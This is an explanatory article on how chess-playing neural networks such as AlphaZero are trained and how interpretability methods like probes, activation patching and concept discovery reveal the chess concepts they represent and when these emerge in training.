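# What chess-playing neural networks represent internally, and what that explains about their play

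## Chess networks and the methods for reading them

A chess-playing neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a description of a chess position and returns a probability for each move. Programmers write the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, so nobody writes down the resulting rule for choosing moves. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover such rules by examining a trained network's internal computation as well as its outputs. Much of this work concerns language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods, most of which chess researchers also use.

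Chess is a convenient subject because the right answers are available. The rules determine the position after any sequence of moves, so researchers can test whether a network keeps track of the board by comparing its internal numbers with the actual position, square by square. Stockfish, an open-source engine that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes as generally considered the strongest available, can score any legal move in any position. Its scores are very good estimates. Precalculated tables give the optimal move with certainty, but only when about seven or fewer pieces are on the board.

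A network also cannot play well by remembering positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. AlphaZero, the program DeepMind introduced in 2017, trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion in all, a tiny fraction of those possible. Openings are an exception because the same first moves recur across many games, so Monroe's group tests its models on positions from later in the game.

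### Strategies as policies

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every position that could arise, including those that never do. A network's policy, its probability distribution over the legal moves in each position, is a strategy in this sense. There are far too many strategies to list. Even if chess had only ten positions with thirty legal moves in each, there would be 30^10, or about 590 trillion, ways to choose one move for each position.

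Each setting of the parameters gives one policy, and each training step changes the parameters slightly, so a training run follows a single path through the space of policies that the network's design can express. Researchers can save the network at intervals and study this path afterwards. Two networks can compute nearly the same policy in quite different ways, so a record of moves, however long, is not enough to determine how a network chooses them.

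*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) divides chess thinking into search, which works through moves and replies, and evaluation, which judges a position as it stands. Search is external when a program runs the network on many positions before choosing a move. A network might also compare lines of play internally, within one forward pass (a single run from input to output). Interpretability studies usually switch off external search, so any remaining skill must come from the forward pass.

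### Four ways of training a network

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its network outputs a policy p, which gives each move a probability, and a value v, which predicts the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in a training game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move. For each move, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N and the average value Q of the positions the search has reached through that move.

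The search repeats one cycle, which *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) breaks into selection, expansion, roll-out and backup. In selection, the program walks down the tree from the root and at each position takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. (The constant c may grow slowly with the number of visits, as in the version given in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022).) When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it and applies the network to it. Older programs would then play random moves to the end of the game (a roll-out), whereas AlphaZero uses the network's value. In the backup step, the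 program carries that value up the path and updates every average, reversing the sign at alternate levels because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has made 25 visits to three moves. Move A has P = 0.6, 18 visits and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.3, 6 visits and Q = 0.05. Both score about 0.26. Move C has P = 0.1, one visit and Q = 0.20, and scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.45, so the next simulation goes to C even though the network gave it a low probability. If the new position is worth 0.50 to the player at the root, C's average value, Q, rises to 0.35 and the search will soon return to it.

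AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in training. Suppose the final visit counts are 200, 40 and 560. Dividing by 800 gives 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70, and this distribution, π, becomes the target for the policy. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c′‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves and the last term keeps the parameters small. With the invented numbers, the policy term is 1.80 for the old probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It cannot fall below 0.75, the figure it reaches when the policy equals π. The improved network then guides the next searches, which give better targets in turn. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) attaches a condition to this: the search improves on the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

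The program also needs to vary its moves, or it would play the same game repeatedly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe a training run in which the program added random noise to the network's probabilities and chose each game's first thirty moves at random, weighted by visit counts. After that it played the most visited move. The network was trained on positions from a store of the latest million, and every 1,000 training steps a newer copy replaced the one generating the games.

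The loss does not dictate how the network computes its answer. The network must reproduce the outcome of 800 simulations in one forward pass, and it could use good rules of thumb, some internal look-ahead, or both.

A second training method treats chess as text. The network receives a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time, and training raises the probability it assigns to the next character. The training includes no search, no reward for winning, and no explicit rules. To play, a program samples characters from the network until they spell a move, which may be illegal. AlphaZero cannot play an illegal move, because the surrounding program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest.

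A network can also be trained to predict an engine's evaluations. Stockfish searches a position and returns an evaluation, and training reduces the gap between that evaluation and the network's prediction. A program turns the predictions into a policy by comparing them across the legal moves and playing the move with the best one. Here too, the network learns the result of a search without the steps that led to it.

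The last method trains a network to imitate people. Monroe's group trained Maia-3, the newest of the Maia models of human play, on fast games from the website Lichess, and balanced the sample so that all skill levels counted equally. The network learns to predict the move the human made, including blunders, and is usually judged by the share of moves it predicts correctly. Its input includes both players' ratings. Each rating is encoded as a weighted average of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% the first vector and 30% the second. A single network can therefore produce different policies for different ratings.

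### Move text and square tokens

A transformer, the design used in language models and most recent chess networks, processes its input as a series of tokens. Which findings about the network are meaningful depends on what those tokens represent.

When the tokens are characters of a game record, the input doesn't include the board position. "exd5" records that a pawn from the e-file captured on d5, but not which piece it captured, and "Nf3" omits the square the knight came from. To determine what is on each square, a network must in effect replay the game, so a researcher who recovers the board from its internal numbers has found something the network computed.

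Other networks receive the board directly. Monroe's design uses 64 tokens, one for each square, and each token encodes which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands there. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids with much the same content. The interesting things to look for inside these networks are those the input does not give explicitly, such as a pin or a future move. Recovering the current board is no discovery, because the input already contains it.

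Even when the input is move text, the network adds no information in the strict mathematical sense, since the moves already determine the board. McGrath's group notes that this is true of neural networks in general, because processing can lose information but never create it. A network can, however, put the information into a form that a simple calculation can extract.

### Elo ratings and log odds

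Playing strength is commonly expressed as an Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the first player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76, and a lead of 400 to 0.91. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a Lichess rating can't be compared directly with a tournament rating. Monroe's group gives a range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Frequent draws compress the scale at the top, as Silver and colleagues point out, so small rating gaps between engines can understate real differences in strength.

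Many studies that tamper with a network measure the effect on its preference for a move in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives the move. An even chance has log odds of 0, and a 90% chance has log odds of 2.2. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, but from 90% only to 58% and from 99% only to 94%. Without the starting probability, it is therefore hard to tell from a change in log odds whether the network would change its move.

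### Probes

A network computes in layers, and its activations are the numbers each layer produces for a given input. In a transformer, every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one token to another, so in a network with one token per square, they move it from one square to another.

One position can illustrate all the methods. White has a rook on e1. Black's king is on g8 behind its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no other piece can interfere. Moving the rook to e8 (Re8) is checkmate. If the h-pawn were on h6 instead, the king could escape to h7, so the same move would only be check. All results for this position below are invented.

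A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the position from the activations. McGrath's group calls such a property a concept and defines it as any function of the position that returns a number, for example 1 if Black's pawns shut in the king and 0 otherwise. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a prediction. The researcher fits the weights on some positions and tests them on others.

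Suppose the probe is right 92% of the time about whether a king is shut in. Part of that accuracy may not come from the network's training. A network with random parameters still mixes the input into thousands of combinations (AlphaZero's has 16,384 activations after each layer), and a probe may be able to work out the answer from those. The probe may also benefit from kings being shut in more often in some kinds of position than in others. To account for these effects, researchers can fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design. If it scores 85% there, only the remaining seven points are evidence of something the network learned. McGrath's group instead used probes on the raw input and probes for a random target as controls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the results with those from random representations and using probes no more complex than necessary, since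 a powerful probe given only the location of the pieces could learn to spot a shut-in king by itself.

The larger difficulty is that a network can contain information without using it to choose a move. Suppose the network marks the king as shut in because its value output depends on that, while its policy favours Re8 only because the move gives check. The probe succeeds, but the fact it detects doesn't affect the choice of move. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the general rule for language models that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. A probe's failure is ambiguous too, because the network may represent the property in a form that the probe cannot express. Probes are best at producing hypotheses. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the move changes.

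### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. It takes three forward passes. In the example, the researcher runs the network on the "clean" position, with mate on e8, and then on the "corrupted" one, with the pawn on h6, and stores the activations from the second run. The third pass uses the clean position again, but with the activations on one square, say h7, replaced at one layer by those from the corrupted run. If the probability of Re8 drops from 90% to 40%, a fall of 2.6 in log odds, then the activations on h7 at that layer held something the network needed.

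*PatchLens* (2026) describes putting clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether the information they carry is enough to restore the move. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run instead tests whether that information was necessary.

The result also depends on the corrupted position. If it differs from the clean one in many ways, nearly every activation will matter and we learn nothing specific. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) generated many small changes to each position and kept those that greatly altered the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, to isolate what only the strong network computes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corruption can change the conclusion, and offers tentative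 evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range of behaviour.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If one attention head carries information from h7 to e8 and the network stops playing Re8 without it, the head contributed to the move. But the component may never output zero in normal operation, so the move could change because later layers received an unfamiliar input. If the move stays the same, the head may still have been in use, because another head can carry the same information.

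Ablation can also test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher takes the probe's weights as a direction w and subtracts from the activations h their component along w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the network then stops finding Re8, there is much stronger evidence that it was using the information, provided the subtraction didn't remove other information too.

### Steering, the logit lens and sparse features

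Steering adds a direction to the network's activations instead of removing something, as ablation does. To find a direction for a shut-in king, a researcher might average the activations over many positions where the king is shut in, then subtract the average over positions where it has an escape square. The researcher then adds this difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the network processes the position with the pawn on h6. If the network now plays Re8 as though the king could not escape, the direction influences its choice. The researcher should also test a random direction of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb a network. Barez's group warns that steering may affect several features at once, so a successful test shows that the direction influences the move but not how.

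The logit lens applies the network's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, without changing the network's computation, to see which move would come out if the computation stopped there. In the example, it might show a routine pawn move in first place after layer 4 and Re8 from layer 9 onwards. Earlier layers may store their results in a format that does not fit the output layer, so a strange move at layer 4 could be an artefact of the method. The lens also does not establish that later layers use the move it displays.

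All these methods except the logit lens need a researcher who already has a property or a component in mind. Sparse features are an attempt to let the network's own activations supply the list. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary D of directions, many more than there are activations at one place in the network, and rewrites each activation vector h as h ≈ Dz, where nearly all entries of z are zero. Its training loss is

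loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse code to predict the output of part of the network from its input, so it approximates a step of the computation.

One entry of z might be active on the black king's square in exactly the positions where the king's own pawns shut it in. The researcher would then label that entry "shut-in king". The label is a guess from examples and may be wrong in positions nobody looked at. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the dictionary can miss some of what the network uses. As with a probe, finding that the feature is active does not show that the network relies on it for Re8. To test that, the researcher has to ablate the feature or steer with it and see whether the move changes.

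## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and when they appear in training

Researchers had found human concepts in image classifiers and language models before anyone looked for them in AlphaZero. Those networks learned from pictures, labels and text that people had produced, so the concepts may have come from the data. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so if it represents king safety or a pinned knight, it learned to do so without human examples.

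McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. They probed the network without its external search, so their results on concepts and move preferences describe what it computes in a single forward pass.

### The concepts and the probe

Fitting a probe requires the correct value of a concept in many thousands of positions, so researchers need a program that computes it. Older chess engines contain many such programs. McGrath and colleagues took 93 quantities from the hand-written formula that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. They chose this 2016 version, which AlphaZero played in its evaluation matches, because Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already compared the two programs' play in detail. Stockfish relied on a hand-written formula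 until version 12 in 2020, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which reuses these concepts to study Leela Chess Zero.

The 93 quantities are versions of 13 terms. Mobility depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack. King safety depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on how well its pawns shelter it. The threats term includes pawns that can safely advance to attack a more valuable piece, as well as undefended pieces. Each term has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two. The most important version is the value for the player to move minus the opponent's. The "total" term is the formula's evaluation of the whole position.

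The researchers also programmed 116 concepts of their own. These are mostly narrower, and many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, whether a bishop is pinned to its king, or whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. For numerical concepts, the researchers used 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 others to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positions so that half contained the concept, which left as few as 50,363 positions to fit the probe when the concept was rare.

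The probes are linear, with weights w and a constant b, and for yes-or-no concepts a logistic function keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Fitting minimises

loss = (1/N) Σ (prediction − true value)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where N is the number of positions and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. This keeps the probe simple, but it can also hide information. The network might, for instance, have one activation per square that signals "the queen here can be captured". A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the other cases.

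For numerical concepts, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, it is twice the accuracy minus one, so 50% accuracy scores 0 and 90% scores 0.8. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. They plotted each concept's scores in what they call a what-when-where plot, a grid with the network's 20 layers along one axis and training steps along the other.

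### Which concepts appear, and where

Stockfish's total evaluation is a demanding concept because it includes all the other terms. McGrath and colleagues predicted it from layer 10 of the network with an r² above 0.75 at 64,000 training steps and later. The r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000.

For many concepts, scores stay low in every layer until about training step 32,000. After that, they rise steeply through the early layers and level off at about layer 10. A second training run, started from different random parameters, produced very similar plots.

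AlphaZero's convolutional design partly explains why probes detect some concepts better in later layers. Each convolution combines information from only a square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop on a1 needs several layers to reach h8. A probe on the first layers can detect that a nearby piece can capture a queen, but long-range captures become detectable deeper in the network.

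The probe's score for a threatened checkmate rises through all 20 layers. To represent this concept, the network has to compute a consequence of a move the opponent has not yet made, and the researchers regard it as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead. A probe can't establish the stronger claim that the network uses the opponent's future move to choose its own.

McGrath's group also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting the total evaluation, which came from about 15 positions, or 0.05% of the test set. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The group's explanation is that Stockfish's search always continues through a sequence of captures, so its formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to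 account for the capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

In well-trained networks, linear probes predict Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms best from an early layer and much less accurately from later ones. (Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.) Later layers may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form the probes can't detect. AlphaZero may also come to value material differently from Stockfish, as Sadler and Regan had already argued from its games. The timing suggests this too, since the score for material in the later layers drops only after about 100,000 training steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer, where early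 layers match human concepts with up to 85% accuracy. It concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but a lower probe score could equally mean that familiar concepts are encoded in a more complicated way.

Other concepts were never predictable. Many of these involve pawns, such as the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop. The researchers suspect the sparsity penalty is the cause, because a probe that covers many pawns across the board needs many weights. Low scores are also hard to interpret for a term like threats, which combines facts about the position with a judgement of how much they matter. AlphaZero could compute every threat but value them differently from Stockfish 8. Pálsson and Björnsson found in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) that even Stockfish's own neural network evaluates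 king safety differently from the hand-written formula.

All these results depend on a list of concepts that people drew up. McGrath's group also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It approximates the activations on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They extracted 36 patterns from each layer, or 720 in total. One in layer 1 marks squares that a piece can reach by a diagonal move of up to three squares, and one in layer 3 counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. Most concept scores stop rising at about layer 10, so the second half of the network is largely unaccounted for. It may be selecting moves, or computing things that were not on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) looks there for concepts that people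 do not yet have.

### What the raw input already provides

Because AlphaZero receives the board as input, each what-when-where plot includes two controls, the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (training step 0). McGrath and colleagues found low scores at both for many concepts and attribute the later increases to changes in the network's representations.

However, a probe can predict some concepts from the input alone. For example, it can predict the total value of one side's pieces at every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training. The input has a separate grid for each kind of piece, so the probe only has to add up the pieces' values.

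The difference between the two sides' material, with the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen), is also an exact weighted sum of the input, yet the probe could predict it only after training. The sparsity penalty can explain this. The exact formula needs a weight for every piece on every square it can occupy, which is 48 squares for pawns and 64 for the others. The absolute weights add up to 2 × (48 × 1 + 64 × 20) = 2,656. Multiplied by 0.003, the smallest λ the researchers tried for numerical concepts, this gives a penalty of about 8. If the two sides typically differ by two points, a probe that always guesses "level" has a squared error of only about 4 and no penalty, so its total is lower than the exact formula's.

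A low score on the input therefore doesn't always mean that the concept is hard to compute from it. In this case, the trained network represents a sum over the whole board in a few activations, where a sparse probe can detect it. The network still had to learn this, but it is less impressive than learning a concept that no simple sum could produce.

The probes trained to predict a random target scored zero everywhere. This rules out overfitting but not much else, since no probe could predict random numbers for positions outside its training data.

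AlphaZero is not publicly available, so nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the study on the same network. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated it on networks from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains by AlphaZero's method and releases its networks. The study used almost the same architecture, tested eight concepts and a random control at 12 checkpoints, and obtained similar results. The findings are therefore not peculiar to DeepMind's network, but both studies would share any weakness in the probes because they used the same method.

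### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation

To relate the concepts to what the network outputs, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction. They used the concepts c to predict AlphaZero's value v:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's own value output. The first version of the prediction used only the differences between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns, and by 128,000 training steps these values were close to those in chess textbooks.

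They then used six of Stockfish's terms, scaled to make their weights comparable. The weights of material and space (the number of safe squares behind a side's front line) were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only from about 32,000, when many concept scores also began to rise. The imbalance term ended up with almost no weight. Probes also couldn't find it in the network's last shared layer, as one would expect if AlphaZero's evaluation makes no direct use of it.

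This links the concepts more closely to the network's play, but the link is still a correlation. The side with more pieces usually wins, so material would help predict any accurate evaluation, however the network computed it.

### How the openings changed

An untrained AlphaZero gives all 20 legal first moves roughly equal probability. McGrath and colleagues tracked how this changed during training by measuring entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. An even choice among n moves has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so the untrained network starts at 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, entropy averaged 2.86 bits across three runs, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

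Human players' choice of first move widened over time, whereas AlphaZero began with every option and discarded most of them. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened with 1.e4, and the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level games, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves.

This comparison is loose. AlphaZero's record includes its play as a complete beginner, while the old games come from people who already knew how to play. The human figures pool many players, whereas AlphaZero's describe a single policy. AlphaZero's training games also contained deliberate randomness, which leaves some probability on every first move, so an entropy of 2.86 bits doesn't mean the network rates seven openings as equally good.

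The network's opening choices narrowed suddenly. The probabilities stayed roughly even for about 25,000 steps, then 1.e4 and 1.d4 became established within about 30,000 steps. The rise of 1.e4 took only 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Against 1.e4, Black's four most popular replies (c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from a combined 20% of the probability to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. After 1.e4 e5, the network took up both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 as White's next move, then dropped 2.d4 almost as quickly. It kept refining its openings for hundreds of thousands of steps.

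Training runs did not all reach the same policy. In the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), McGrath and colleagues compared Black's replies in four fully trained networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

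Many strong players now consider Nf6 (the Berlin defence) and a6 equally good, although they long thought Nf6 slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. Each network gave most of its probability to one of the two moves rather than dividing it evenly, and this preference formed early in training. Self-play may reinforce small differences, since a network that gives one reply slightly more probability will generate more games with it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

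### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

Kramnik studied games between successive checkpoints before he had seen the other results. The network from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games. He judged that the earlier network evaluated pieces only crudely and that it lost material in exchanges.

The network from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety. The earlier network underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. For 128,000 steps against 64,000, McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which total 80 games, not the stated 100. In these games, Kramnik thought the later network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended accurately and won with the extra material.

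His order, with material first and king safety later, agrees with the weights in the value analysis. This is one expert's impression, but he formed it without having seen the measurements.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before long-term positional play. To test this, McGrath's group had checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The network from step 64,000 was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from step 32,000 in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. The network from step 128,000 led the one from step 64,000 by 152 points in sharp openings and 123 in quiet ones. The differences between sharp and quiet openings are small, and quiet openings tend to produce draws (58% of games in the later comparison, against 34% in sharp openings), which would shrink the stronger network's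 lead whatever it had learned. The researchers call the result circumstantial.

The timelines are consistent with one another. AlphaZero learns most of what it will learn about material between steps 10,000 and 30,000, many concepts become predictable from about step 32,000, and standard openings appear between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. This is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because almost everything about the network was improving quickly in that period. The exact steps also depend on training settings, such as how often a newer network takes over generating games. A stronger test would be to ablate the network's representation of material and see whether its opening preferences collapsed. The researchers discussed such interventions but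 did not try one.

### Represented concepts and played moves in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both the play and the internal representations of an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a connected chain between their own two edges. One Hex concept is the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

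They used a stricter control than a random target. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so the shuffled boards contained all the original information but no meaningful Hex patterns. They ran the network on these boards, fitted new probes for the same concepts, and subtracted their accuracy from that of the original probes. They call the difference selectivity.

Most concepts passed this test, and the control showed that some scores were misleading. Probes easily detected ladders, which are races along the edge of the board, but they did nearly as well on shuffled boards, probably because ladders occur in few places and a probe can learn to recognise them without much help from the network.

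To test play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each concept. On most of them, the program would lose unless it used the concept correctly. It passed these tests by the end of training, and its search began to pass them before the network's own policy did. Play also improved before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. Apparently the search finds the right moves first, and the network learns the concept as it learns to predict the search's choices. If chess training works the same way, some of the concepts that emerge in AlphaZero at about step 32,000 may result from better moves in its training games, rather than being what first made those moves possible.

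The program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played in one in 25% of the tests. It may still have recognised them. Training rewards a win but not a quick one, so a wasted move in a won position isn't penalised. A network's play can therefore understate what it represents, while a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

In Hex, concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to find in the final layers, and those useful only in the longer term were easiest to find in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar pattern in the AlphaZero chess plots, where the layers that best predict check come later than those that best predict imbalance. They did not alter any representation to see whether the moves changed, so the link between concept and move remains a correlation in Hex too.

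Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, came closer to a direct test in chess. They trained versions of Stockfish's neural network on data that excluded every position with a particular concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, and measured how much strength each version lost in games. For comparison, they included a concept that should not matter, exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to a concept's importance, and Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, describes probe accuracy and importance as "only moderately correlated". Stockfish's network is much shallower than AlphaZero's, and Pálsson and Björnsson probed it after only two layers, so the correlation could differ in AlphaZero.

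## New concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody has programmed, so the probing studies could not show whether AlphaZero's network holds chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network's activations for such knowledge without a list of concepts. They discarded candidates that seemed useless or familiar, then had four of the world's strongest players study examples of some that remained. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports each player's score as a number of puzzles solved.

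Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must help with some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a direction in the activations of one layer, as a linear probe does. But they want concepts that explain a plan, so the direction has to fit a whole sequence of positions.

### Deriving a concept vector from the search

AlphaZero's tree search supplies the examples. From a starting position it produces a preferred line of play, and the same tree contains inferior lines, which have lower value estimates or fewer visits. The researchers run the network on the positions in both lines. Call the activations t moves into the preferred line z⁺ₜ, and those t moves into an inferior line z⁻ₜ. If the preferred line works by increasing some concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces, then the concept's direction v should have a larger product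 with z⁺ₜ than with z⁻ₜ at every step. The researchers therefore solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here T is the length of the line. As with the penalty in McGrath's probes, keeping ‖v‖₁ small makes v depend on few activations. As written, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible ‖v‖₁. A working version must require the left side to exceed the right by some margin, say 1.

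Suppose there are only three activations and two steps. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. With a margin of 1, the best solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation is higher by 2 in the preferred line at both steps, so weighting it alone by 0.5 meets the margin.

Some good plans work by preventing something, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. To reduce noise, they add inequalities that compare the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off later, after one move, two moves and so on, up to five moves before its end.

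Even so, the inequalities are easy to satisfy. A preferred line ten moves long yields at most about 60 of them, while v has 16,384 entries in the layers the researchers used. A solution will nearly always exist, even if no meaningful concept distinguishes the two lines. One uninformative solution is a direction that tracks how good the player's position is, because preferred lines lead to better positions. The results therefore depend heavily on which positions the researchers use and which solutions they discard.

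The researchers selected positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Whatever explains such a difference probably emerged late in training.

Schut and colleagues chose the layers by measuring rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of activation vectors. In layer 19, the last layer that the policy and value share, the activations had a rank of 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmaster games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had almost equal ranks (728 and 730), so they argue that a greater variety of positions does not explain the gap. Rank is a crude proxy for the number of concepts, though, because a direction counts in full even if the activations hardly vary along it.

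### The teachability and novelty filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers search for new positions in which v satisfies the same inequalities along AlphaZero's preferred and inferior lines. They call these positions prototypes and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero network. The student is an earlier checkpoint, the latest one that agrees with the teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Training reduces

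loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

summed over the moves in each training prototype, where p is the teacher's probability for a move and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the two policies are identical. The researchers then count how often student and teacher choose the same move in the test prototypes.

A stronger teacher can improve a weak student with almost any material, so a second group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. They improved much less on the concept's test positions than the students trained on its prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student from training step 16,000 to a level that self-play took another 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. This is good evidence that the prototypes have something in common, because a direction that only tracked which side was better would select ordinary positions, which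 should teach no more than random ones.

However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. Some of the benefit was therefore not specific to the concept, and the prototypes may be more instructive than the average position.

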